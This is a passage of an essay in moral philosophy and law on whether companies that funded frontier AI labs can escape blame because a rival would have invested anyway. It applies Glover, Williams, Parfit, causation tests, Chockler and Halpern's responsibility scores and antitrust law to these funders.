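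A funder might admit that it made a difference but say that the difference was too small to matter, perhaps because a replacement would have arrived two weeks later. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the second, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No villager can notice what any one bandit takes, but they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm.

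By the same reasoning, if 20 investments each brought a dangerous AI system forward by two weeks, each funder would be responsible for two of the 40 weeks. The argument applies only to harms that come in degrees, such as lost time for safety research. It doesn't apply when the outcome depends on reaching a threshold, as in an election, and one contribution doesn't affect whether the threshold is reached.

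MacAskill defends taking some harmful jobs with an argument close to the replaceability defence. He imagines that Sophie, the graduate in his charity example, becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary. If she refuses the job, another engineer will take it and cause at least as much pollution. Taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations.

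MacAskill's conditions are stricter when the replacement would have harmed different people. For example, a financial trader whose bets make wheat prices less stable may hurt some poor families whom another trader would not have hurt. In such cases, MacAskill requires that the harm be an unintended side effect, and that it be either smaller than the harm the replacement would have done or outweighed by a much greater good. He does not defend jobs such as hit man or child trafficker.

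A hyperscaler may be able to show that it did not intend the harm, but it will struggle to point to a greater good. Sophie's donations happen only because she took the job, whereas if a lab would have been funded anyway, most of the benefits of its models would also have come anyway. A replaceable funder therefore cannot set those benefits against the harm. MacAskill was also asking which job to take to do the most good, and Glover warned against confusing the judgement of an act with the judgement of the person who did it. Their arguments can show that funding a lab was not wrong by consequentialist standards, but they do not settle whether the funder is blameworthy.

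### If it matters who does it

In the second half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a young chemist in poor health who is struggling to find work. The strain is hurting his small children. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the research will continue even if George refuses, and that the chemist who would take the job instead would work on it with more enthusiasm.

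A consequentialist would tell George to accept, but Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse. Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives in a South American town. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams accepted that Jim should probably shoot, but argued that if Jim refused, the killings would still be Pedro's act, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative".

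This helps to separate the funders' responsibilities. If Microsoft had refused OpenAI and Amazon had funded it, Amazon would have been responsible for that choice, just as Microsoft is responsible for its own. A company that says the competition left it no alternative sounds rather like the captain.

Williams's other argument, about integrity, is harder to apply to companies. George's opposition to chemical warfare is part of who he is, so taking the job would cut him off from his own convictions. A company that never objected to faster AI development would give up no such conviction by funding a lab. MacAskill similarly points out that many graduates have no deep commitment against the industry they might join. He adds that integrity can favour taking the job. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more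 integrity than he would have by refusing.

Of the funders discussed so far, Open Philanthropy was the most likely to face George's problem, because it was already worried about AI risks when it recommended its 2017 grant to OpenAI. It acted more like Engels, hoping to influence the lab from inside. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would need to show a comparable commitment before integrity could count for or against their decisions.

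Critics of George's refusal say that he keeps his hands clean while other people suffer the consequences. Glover called the thought behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover compared this attitude to that of a wicked old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a burning lake by an onion, her one gift to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

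In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replied that whether a refusal is self-indulgent depends on its motive. A chemist who refuses to make chemical weapons because he is horrified by what they do is thinking about the victims, while one who refuses because he enjoys seeing himself as decent is thinking about himself. Either chemist could say "not through me." Consequentialists can be self-indulgent too, if they care more about being benevolent than about the people they help.

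The reply clears George of a bad motive but does not show that he is right to refuse when others will suffer for it. For a company, the motive may matter less than the effect. A hyperscaler that refused to fund a lab mainly to improve its own image would be self-indulgent in Williams's sense, but the refusal might still do some good if the company gave its reasons publicly.

Two of Williams's assumptions also limit how far his argument applies to funders. He assumed that the person choosing knows beyond reasonable doubt what will follow a refusal, but no hyperscaler knew this. He also set aside people acting in public roles, such as politicians, because others rely on them to get results. Executives are in a somewhat similar position, since shareholders expect them to make money. That may limit what an executive can refuse on grounds of personal conscience, but it does not excuse the company.

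Williams's argument is mainly about whether an act is wrong. It gives non-consequentialists a reason to say that funding a lab can be wrong even if another company would have funded it. It does not show how much blame a funder deserves.

### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

A funder could accept that its decision was its own and still deny responsibility for what followed. In his 1978 essay *Ability and Responsibility*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it, a principle that would support this denial. In one of his examples, a man on a runaway horse can steer but can't stop. He dislikes Romans, so he takes the road he thinks leads to Rome, hoping the horse will injure somebody there, and it does. He doesn't know that every road ahead leads to Rome. Van Inwagen thought the rider was not responsible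 for the fact that a runaway horse had injured some Romans.

On this principle, a perfectly replaceable Microsoft would not be responsible for the fact that OpenAI had $1 billion to spend in 2019. But van Inwagen treated particular events differently from general facts. He thought an event with different causes would have been a different event, so a murderer can be responsible for the death he caused even if a second murderer was waiting. Microsoft could likewise be responsible for the particular events its money and machines caused.

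John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza rejected the principle that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. In their best-known example, Betty, a soldier, sets off explosives on a glacier and starts an avalanche that destroys an enemy camp. Unknown to her, the glacier was already breaking up, and a natural avalanche would have destroyed the camp at the same moment. Fischer and Ravizza thought Betty was responsible for the camp's destruction although she could not have prevented it. In their view, responsibility depends on how the outcome actually came about, and the glacier's natural breakup played no part in it.

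Both judgements seem right, probably because Betty starts the avalanche, whereas the rider only redirects a danger that is already moving. Funders have done both. OpenAI was already renting machines from Google when it moved its computing to Microsoft, so to that extent Microsoft, like the rider, redirected something already under way. The $1 billion and the new supercomputer were more like Betty's explosives. They are a case of pre-emption, in which one party causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused.

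Betty and the rider also knew nothing about the backup, so they are most like a funder that learns years later that a rival was ready to invest. A funder that knew about the rival at the time would at least have had a reason, as George did, to think refusing was pointless.

Even if van Inwagen was right that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented, being replaceable is not enough to excuse a company, because refusing to invest is only one way to prevent an outcome. A hyperscaler might also have lobbied for safety rules, tried to persuade other investors to stay away, or offered the lab money on condition that it slowed down. Microsoft has many more such options than a junior chemist, and to be excused it would have to show that none of them would have worked.

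Harry Frankfurt's examples, which he introduced in 1969, often come up in this debate, but they concern whether a person could have acted differently, not whether someone else would have done the same thing. In one version, a neuroscientist called Billy has secretly put a chip in Suzy's brain that will make her throw a stone at a window if she is about to decide not to. She decides to throw it for her own reasons, and the chip does nothing. Most people think she is blameworthy. Frankfurt used such cases to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided.

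Some philosophers reply that Suzy still had an alternative, because she might not have chosen to throw the stone, even though she would then have been forced to. Whether or not they are right, a funder's position is different, because nobody would have forced Microsoft to invest if it had said no. Microsoft can argue only that the outcome was unavoidable. Frankfurt's examples therefore don't directly excuse or condemn Microsoft, though they do suggest that a backup which never acts is a poor excuse.

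Van Inwagen and his critics disagree about which outcomes a funder can be blameworthy for. If van Inwagen is right, a fully replaceable funder might also have less of a duty to repair the harm, but its decision to invest could still be wrong.

### If the funder did not care enough

Gunnemyr and Touborg argue in *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (2023) that people are blameworthy for a bad outcome when it happened because they did not care enough. On their account, the outcome must be worse than some alternative, and the person's lack of concern for what made it worse must have helped cause the outcome.

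On one account, a cause must be connected to the outcome by a continuous chain of events, and it must make the outcome more secure than it would otherwise have been. An outcome is more secure if more things would have had to be different for it not to happen.

In their main example of a backup, Suzy throws a stone through an elderly couple's window to upset them. Billy also wants the window broken and would have thrown a stone if she hadn't. A chain of events led from Suzy's ill will to the broken window, but not from Billy's, because he walked away. Suzy's ill will also made the breakage more secure. Two people would have had to behave better for the window to survive, but if Suzy had cared about the couple, only Billy would have had to. Suzy is therefore blameworthy for the broken window even though it would have been broken anyway.

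The replaceability defence has the same structure. If Microsoft cared too little about the risks of funding a lab, and Amazon would have funded it instead with just as little care, Microsoft's carelessness still helped to make the outcome secure, so Amazon's readiness to invest does not remove Microsoft's blame.

Gunnemyr and Touborg also explain why the defence can seem persuasive. Ann, Beth and Claire all paint their boats with a cheap, toxic paint that is destroying a lake. The lake would recover if two of them changed paint, but none does. Ann says her choice made no difference because the others didn't care. Beth and Claire can say the same, and if all three excuses work, nobody is to blame for the dead lake. The excuses also conflict, since Ann treats Beth's indifference as fixed while Beth treats Ann's that way. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would have the same problem if each cited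 the others as its excuse.

Under this account, funders can still avoid blame in several ways. The best is for a company to show that it would have invested even if it had cared as much as it should, because Gunnemyr and Touborg compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had cared enough. If a company that took the risks seriously would have funded OpenAI in 2019 because it expected much more good than harm, any carelessness at Microsoft made no difference to the investment. The published emails from that year are mostly about Google's lead and Microsoft's expected returns, but they do not prove that nobody at Microsoft thought about the risks.

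The account also has the odd implication that a careless funder might escape blame for the outcome because its rival was conscientious. In the window example, Suzy's ill will makes a difference to security partly because Billy might have had a change of heart. If a rival had already thought hard about the risks and would still have invested, there is no similar change of heart to count. Gunnemyr and Touborg could avoid this result by also counting the possibility that the rival would have reached a different conclusion, and they leave room for such additions.

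Blame on this account also has to match what the person failed to care about. In another version of the story, the old man sees the broken window and dies of a heart attack. Suzy is not blameworthy for his death if she cared properly about his life and only wanted to annoy him. Similarly, a funder that ignored the danger of rushed products would not automatically be blameworthy for every later harm, such as a criminal's unforeseeable use of a model.

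Gunnemyr and Touborg address what people are blameworthy for and leave aside how blameworthy they are. Their account is the strongest reply to the claim that a replaceable funder deserves no blame, but it does not rule out that such a funder deserves somewhat less blame than an irreplaceable one.

### "The replacement would have been worse"

A funder may argue that its replacement would have done more harm. Unlike in the ordinary replaceability defence, the funder is claiming that its funding made a difference for the better. If the claim is true, the funding may not have been wrong at all.

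MacAskill's main example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have. Most people admire him, although he worked for a murderous regime. His case suggests that a hyperscaler citing replaceability in its defense would have to show that it did more good or less harm than another funder would have.

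A company that defends its investment by saying it kept out a worse funder would need to have had a good reason, at the time, to think its likely replacement was worse. Microsoft might name Musk, who had proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. But that proposal had probably lapsed by 2019, and it is not obvious that Tesla would have made OpenAI more dangerous. Saying that some unknown investor might have been less responsible is not enough.

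The funder would also have to use its position to reduce the harm, as Schindler did. Amazon and Google could not do this through their non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI, but the best evidence of how it used that influence is a second-hand account of a revenue target. Open Philanthropy, which had a seat on OpenAI's board, came closer to meeting this condition. A hyperscaler could strengthen its case by publishing a safety condition from one of its contracts or by naming a release it asked a lab to delay.

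The good the investment did must also outweigh any harm it added. If a less careful rival lost the chance to fund a lab and spent the money on its own models instead, the lab may have become slightly safer, but the rival may also have become stronger.

Blame also depends on the funder's reasons. A company that invested for profit and happened to keep out a worse owner did some good by luck. Its act might not have been wrong, but the good result is not evidence that the company cared about doing good.

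The argument that a responsible company should fund AI before a less responsible one does is attractive to everyone in a race, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Altman's 2015 case for getting to AI before Google was a version of it. If every funder believes it is the responsible one, some of them must be wrong, but all of them invest and the competition speeds up.

### Investing to keep a rival out

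Companies sometimes invest in a lab so that a competitor won't. The FTC found such a motive in at least one cloud company, and Microsoft's executives worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. This motive seems to help the replaceability defence, because a company would act on it only if it thought the competitor might invest.

A company can have good reason to invest in a lab to keep it from a rival, even if it thinks the rival probably won't fund it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will fund a lab, and that losing the lab to the rival would cost it $10 billion. It could sensibly invest up to $2 billion just to avoid that risk, while believing there was an 80% chance that nobody else would invest. Evidence that a funder feared a rival therefore doesn't prove that it thought itself replaceable.

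The rival may also have wanted a smaller role, as Amazon may have in 2018. A company that feared losing a customer can argue that it was replaceable as a supplier, but not necessarily as an investor.

Even if a company was sure that a rival would have invested, this motive would do little to lessen its blame. The motive shows concern about market share, whereas Gunnemyr and Touborg would ask whether the company cared about the people the technology might harm. Companies also create this fear in one another. Microsoft invests because Amazon might, Amazon invests because Google might, and each company's willingness to invest gives the next a reason to hurry. A company that helped create this pressure cannot treat it as something it had no part in.

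Keeping a rival out would better justify a company's investment if the rival were clearly more dangerous, but the company would then have to meet the conditions for claiming that its replacement would have been worse.

### Taking credit and refusing blame

If replaceability reduces a funder's blame, it also reduces its credit, as it does for Sophie in MacAskill's charity example. If a rival would have provided nine tenths of what Microsoft gave OpenAI, Microsoft made a difference of one tenth to both the benefits and the harms. If Nadella was claiming credit when he testified that nobody else would sponsor the lab, Microsoft must also accept the blame that comes with being irreplaceable.

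A company could try to avoid this by applying the two claims to different decisions. Microsoft might say that it was irreplaceable in 2019 and replaceable by late 2025, which is consistent and roughly fits the evidence. But it would then accept full responsibility for its 2019 investment, the most important one it made.

Microsoft could also say that its funding was necessary for the good effects but not for the bad ones. Perhaps Google would have started a race anyway, while only Microsoft's money could have produced a popular assistant like ChatGPT. This is possible but hard to show, because the same models produced both the benefits and the competition. ChatGPT, for example, helped millions of people and also pushed Google to release its own chatbot.

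Microsoft might instead deserve credit for courage, since it took a risk that others avoided, and courage can deserve praise whatever the result. But if praise depends on the funder's attitude, blame should too. Microsoft would then be judged on how much it cared about the risks to other people, as well as on how much it was willing to lose.

The same consistency should apply to money. It would be odd for a company to keep the whole return on its investment but count only its tenth of the difference when asked to compensate victims. An argument for compensation based on the company's gains therefore holds even if the replaceability defence succeeds on every other question.

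### The same argument about arms sales

Governments have used the replaceability defence for decades to justify selling weapons. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said in 2002 that closing the country's defence industry would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes the remark and argues against it.

Most consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, so if refusing to sell arms would change nothing, they have no reason to call the sale wrong. Butterflies and Wheels is therefore mistaken to reply that, for a consequentialist, an act with bad consequences is wrong even if someone else would have done it. Glover described a real problem, using the examples of British arms sales to South Africa and the chemical weapons scientist.

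Butterflies and Wheels has a better argument about blame. A group of young men meets an old man walking alone, and one of them is determined that somebody in the group will rob him. If another member robs the old man, that member is still to blame. Like the torturer's excuse, this example shows that most people do not accept replaceability as a complete defence when the harm is obvious and deliberate.

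An investment in an AI lab is easier to defend than many arms sales. A government that sells weapons to a violent regime can usually guess how the regime will use them, whereas Microsoft could not know in 2019 what OpenAI would build and had reason to expect large benefits. This uncertainty reduces a funder's blame whether or not someone else would have provided the money, so a hyperscaler may do better to rely on uncertainty than on replaceability.

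In another way the hyperscaler's position is worse than that of a government that sells a shipment of rifles once and may have no control over them afterwards. The hyperscaler supplies a lab with compute for years and can ask about the risks each time it negotiates a new contract. Microsoft may have had a good excuse in 2019 for not knowing how fast the race would become, but it could not use the same excuse when it agreed to new terms in 2025.

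Arms sales also show that competitors' willingness to sell can change. In 1977, two years after Glover's essay, the United Nations Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa. South Africa still found some foreign suppliers and made many weapons itself, but governments could no longer assume that their competitors would sell if they did not. Competition law limits what rival cloud companies may agree among themselves, so they would probably need governments to set a similar rule. A cloud company that defends its investment by saying a rival would have made it should at least be able to say whether it ever supported such a rule.

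## Sharing blame among firms that could replace one another

Microsoft, Google and Amazon could each point to the other two as an excuse, like the boat owners who together killed the lake. The same problem arises in cases about guns and poison, and philosophers and lawyers have several ways to avoid concluding that nobody caused the harm.

### Why the but-for test clears everyone

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that two people, X and Y, shoot him at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would have died even if one of them had not fired. Under the but-for test, neither X nor Y caused his death.

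Suppose a lab needs $1 billion, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon each give it $1 billion on the same day. This is overdetermination, because each contribution alone would have been enough. The lab would still have been funded if any one company had refused. Suppose instead that only Microsoft pays, but Google and Amazon were ready to pay if it refused. This is pre-emption. Under the but-for test, no company then counts as a cause of the funding, because a rival would have replaced Microsoft and the rivals themselves gave nothing.

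Parfit still thought that we should measure an act's benefit or harm by the difference it makes. In one of his examples, you are one of four people who can raise a lift by standing on a platform and so save a hundred trapped miners. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place, and you could save ten other people by yourself elsewhere. You should leave, because the other four will save the miners without you. Here replaceability is a good reason to go and do more good, whereas a funder uses it to excuse a harm.

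### What the companies did together

Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In the shooting example, X and Y together kill Parfit, so each acts wrongly. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that limit, the dancer Fred Astaire would also be guilty, since Parfit would have survived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

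If three companies fund a lab at once and any one of them would have been enough, all three belong to the group responsible. Cases where one company funds the lab before a rival can are harder. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks Parfit into drinking poison, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit counts both as members of the group, although the poison had no effect. A rival could therefore share responsibility for a lab's funding even if its own money never arrived. But X had already given the poison, and a rival that was merely willing to invest has done nothing as definite. A rival that had already sent the lab a signed offer would be more like X.

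Parfit's next case is more helpful to late funders. X has again poisoned him, and Y can save a third person's life only by doing something that will also kill Parfit at once. Parfit thought that Y should do it and that X was the real murderer, because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. A company that invested in OpenAI in 2025 is a poor match for Y, even though Microsoft's early money had helped to start the race. Y's act left Parfit no worse off and saved someone else, whereas a late investor may speed up the race further.

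Several groups can also tie for smallest. If five people stand on the platform that needs four, any two could have stopped the rescue by leaving, so ten pairs tie. The same happens if a lab needs $2 billion and three companies give $1 billion each. Any two could have left the lab short by withholding their money, and each company belongs to two of the three pairs.

Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that, judged by all the facts, X and Y act wrongly together but neither does so individually. Blame depends instead on what each had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each attempted murder and could fairly get a murderer's punishment. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would.

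The difficult case is when the gunmen had no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit thought that blame would then depend on why they fired. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* goes further and argues, against his original view, that people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly. Both positions excuse a hyperscaler only if it was close to certain that its rivals would have provided the funding, and the evidence suggests that Microsoft was not certain in 2019. Even a company that was certain would have to explain its motives.

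### The NESS test

Legal scholars have a different solution, which keeps the focus on each party's own act. In 1985, the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J.L. Mackie. According to Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001), most scholars consider Wright's version better than Hart and Honoré's.

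Under the test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. In the case of overdetermination, one such set contains Google's $1 billion and the lab's staff, plans and machines, but not the money from Microsoft or Amazon. Without Google's money, the rest of the set is not enough, so Google's payment is a cause. By the same reasoning, Microsoft's and Amazon's payments are causes too.

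In a case of pre-emption, Microsoft's payment passes Wright's test in the same way. Google's readiness to pay does not, because Google would have paid only if Microsoft had refused, which it did not. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, an email to other legal scholars, points out that anyone using the test must first decide whether the possible causes overlapped or one pre-empted the other. A poisoner is not a cause of death if someone shoots the victim before the poison can work. Parfit's group included the poisoner, so his approach differs from Wright's on how to treat a rival whose offer came too late.

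Ken, a colleague replying to Neyers, added that a backup waiting to act is not itself a cause, but it makes the but-for test unusable for the cause that did operate. He applied this only where the backup's act would have been wrongful. That condition is unlikely to help hyperscalers, because if funding the lab was wrongful, a similar rival's funding would probably have been wrongful too. If funding it was innocent, a company needs no defence.

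The test's drawback is that it counts even very small contributors as causes. If a lab needs $1 billion and raises $1.5 billion from many investors, someone who gave $1 million is a necessary element of some combination that only just reaches $1 billion. The test therefore counts that investor as a cause, just as it does a company that gave $500 million. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation from legal responsibility and liability, so he does not need causation alone to settle who should pay.

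### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a score instead of a yes or no. The score is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change to make the act pivotal, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. An act that is not a cause at all scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is already pivotal, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

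When three companies fund a lab at once and any one of them would have been enough, each company is pivotal only if the other two withdraw. So k is 2 for each company, and each scores 1/3.

To model pre-emption, we record two facts about each rival: whether it was ready to invest and whether it did. Google and Amazon were ready but did not invest. Chockler and Halpern's definition lets us hold some facts fixed at their actual values without counting them as changes. If we hold fixed that neither rival invested, the lab gets no funding if Microsoft refuses. No fact had to change to make Microsoft's decision critical, so k is 0 and Microsoft scores 1. Google and Amazon score 0 because their readiness did not cause the funding.

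Chockler and Halpern's example gives this answer only with a qualification. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, Suzy scores 1. But Billy's aim is perfect, so it may be unreasonable to imagine him throwing and missing when Suzy does not throw. If we rule that case out, we have to imagine that Billy did not throw, and that one change lowers Suzy's score to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern seem to prefer 1/2, which is also the figure in their introduction. Under the same rule, a funder with two ready rivals would score 1/3, the same as if all three had paid.

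| Situation | But-for test | NESS test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies fund, one would be enough | No company is a cause | All three are causes | 1/3 each |
| One funds, two stand ready | No company is a cause | Only the funder is a cause | Funder 1, or 1/3 under the stricter rule; rivals 0 |
| One funds, nobody stands ready | The funder is a cause | The funder is a cause | 1 |

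So the replaceability defence partly depends on whether it is reasonable to imagine a ready rival holding back. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, later discussed a definition of cause that considers how normal the imagined situation is. Unlike a rock already in flight, a company can still hold back. Microsoft expected Amazon to take over as OpenAI's supplier in 2018, but Google did so instead. It is not strange to imagine an interested company never signing, so a score of 1 seems fairer for most of these deals. The stricter rule better suits cases where a rival had made a firm offer, as other investors in effect did when Google bought shares in Anthropic's listing.

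The scores also don't add up to a fixed total. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters scores 1, for a total of 6. Parfit made a similar point about blame in his 1988 draft, denying that each of two murderers deserves only half the blame that a lone murderer would. So a company's score of 1/3 doesn't mean that the other two thirds belong to its rivals.

The score also ignores how much each party contributed. Suppose Microsoft supplies all the compute a lab needs, and Amazon and Google each supply half of what it needs. The lab would have run short only if Microsoft and at least one of the others had refused. Each company needs one other refusal to become pivotal, so all three score 1/2, although Microsoft supplied as much as the other two together. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the score for ignoring that one party may belong to every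 group that could have changed the outcome. It instead uses the Shapley value, which is the fraction of all possible orders of refusal in which a given party's refusal tips the outcome. Here Microsoft would get 2/3, and Amazon and Google 1/6 each.

### Blame and what the funder believed

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. An agent's blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the rest have 0, but each has blame of 1/10.

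Blame under this measure therefore depends on what a funder expected when it made its decision. Suppose a company considers its rivals before funding a lab and concludes the following.

| Rivals ready to invest (invented figures) | Probability | Score if rivals can hold back | Score under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| One | 30% | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two | 20% | 1 | 1/3 |
| Degree of blame | | 1 | 0.72 |

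Even under the rule that suits it best, the company's blame is 0.72, because it thought there was an even chance that nobody else would invest. A company that assumed two rivals were ready would have a blame of only 1/3 by its own beliefs. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. By his own beliefs his blame is 0, but a lawyer could argue that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure, and judge him by what he would then have known. Likewise, if a few phone calls would have given the second company the odds in the table, 0.72 is a fairer figure for it than 1/3.

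Uncertainty about the harm lowers the score much more. If the company thought its funding had only a 10% chance of leading to a particular harm, its responsibility is 0 in the other 90% of situations, so its blame for that harm falls to 0.1, or 0.07 under the stricter rule. A low score does not make the decision acceptable, since a 10% chance of a disaster may be far too high. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the agent's alternatives, which both matter to a moral judgement.

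### Whether the companies should have refused together

One alternative was for the firms to refuse together. Parfit argued in 1984 that doing the best you can, given what others do, may not be enough. He said you should also ask whether you belong to a group that could have achieved something better, and that if you could have persuaded the group to act, you should have done so. On this view, a funder that says a rival would have invested anyway should also be asked whether it tried to talk the rival out of it.

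This matters most where the replaceability defence is strongest. In 2019 Microsoft could probably have kept OpenAI short of money largely on its own, but by autumn 2023 neither Google nor Amazon could have done the same to Anthropic for long unless the other also refused to fund it.

The 1988 draft suggests that a company should refuse without waiting for others if a lone refusal does no harm and there is the slightest chance that enough others will also refuse. But if a lone refusal makes things worse, for instance by leaving the lab to a careless rival, the company first needs to know what the others will do. One solution, which Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons*, is for each party to promise to act on condition that all the others make the same promise. He thought this would rarely work in large groups, because unanimity is hard to obtain. Three companies could manage it much more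 easily, but competition law exists largely to prevent agreements between rivals.

### Competition law

AI companies have been sued over an alleged agreement milder than a joint refusal to fund. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the four companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the leaders made an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

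Microsoft and Amazon are not among the defendants, but an agreement between them and Google to stop funding outside labs would probably look worse to a court. Lawyers call this a group boycott. It would weaken OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Google's and Amazon's main competitors, so judges would have good reason to doubt that safety was the motive.

An agreement might be unlawful even if safety was the real motive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether AI companies that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned against weighing safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that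 the ban kept structures safe. Another noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, but it included experts from across the political spectrum.

An antitrust exemption also faces political opposition. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

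Legal risk can deter companies even from lawful cooperation. Employees of leading developers often name their own lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not collaborating more, according to Just Security. The government made this worse in late 2024 by withdrawing its 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responds to a February 2026 inquiry into what should replace them. The old guidelines were still in force when Microsoft invested in 2019 and when Google and Amazon did in 2023, so the companies had more official guidance for their early decisions than for their recent ones.

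Competition law excuses a company for not signing a pact, but the company could still act in other ways. It can decide on its own not to fund a lab, and the subscribers suing the labs say they don't object to a company slowing down individually. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules, or ask for an antitrust exemption. Rivals can also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. ProMarket notes that the department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter does not rule out later enforcement and would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, but a company that had asked for one could show that it had tried. No public record seems to show that Microsoft, Google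 or Amazon asked for a letter about refusing to fund frontier labs.

### Companies outside the agreement

A lawful joint refusal could still fail if other companies funded the labs instead. In 2019 that possibility was a weak excuse for funding OpenAI, because few other companies could have supplied what it needed. By 2026 there were enough other suppliers and investors that a joint refusal by the three hyperscalers would have slowed the labs considerably but probably not stopped them.

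A Chinese company would be unlikely to replace Microsoft as OpenAI's backer, but a Chinese lab might overtake OpenAI if OpenAI slowed down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with the profit motive and opposition from President Trump, whose administration does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. One could argue from this that refusing to fund a lab would do little good or even some harm. That argument is separate from the claim that the lab would have found its money elsewhere, because it would apply even to a funder that nobody could replace.

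More outsiders also lower a funder's score under Chockler and Halpern's stricter rule. A funder with two rivals ready to step in scores 1/3, and one with five scores 1/6, although both have done the same thing. If the score measured blame, each new company willing to fund a risky lab would reduce the existing funder's blame. If rivals can hold back, the score stays at 1 however many there are, and the number of outsiders affects only whether a joint refusal would have worked.

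## Experiments on how replaceability affects blame and behaviour

Ordinary people tend to hold someone only modestly less responsible when others could easily have taken that person's place. Economists have also found that many people behave more selfishly when they think refusing would change nothing.

These results help explain why the replaceability defence appeals to people. They are weaker evidence about Microsoft, Google and Amazon, because the participants were individuals, many of them students, making choices worth a few euros.

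### How people judge a replaceable helper

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people to imagine villages that build ships. Each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. In every scene the village had built its ship, and participants rated how responsible each helper was on a scale from 0 to 100. The helpers had done equally necessary work and differed only in how many other villagers could have done the same job.

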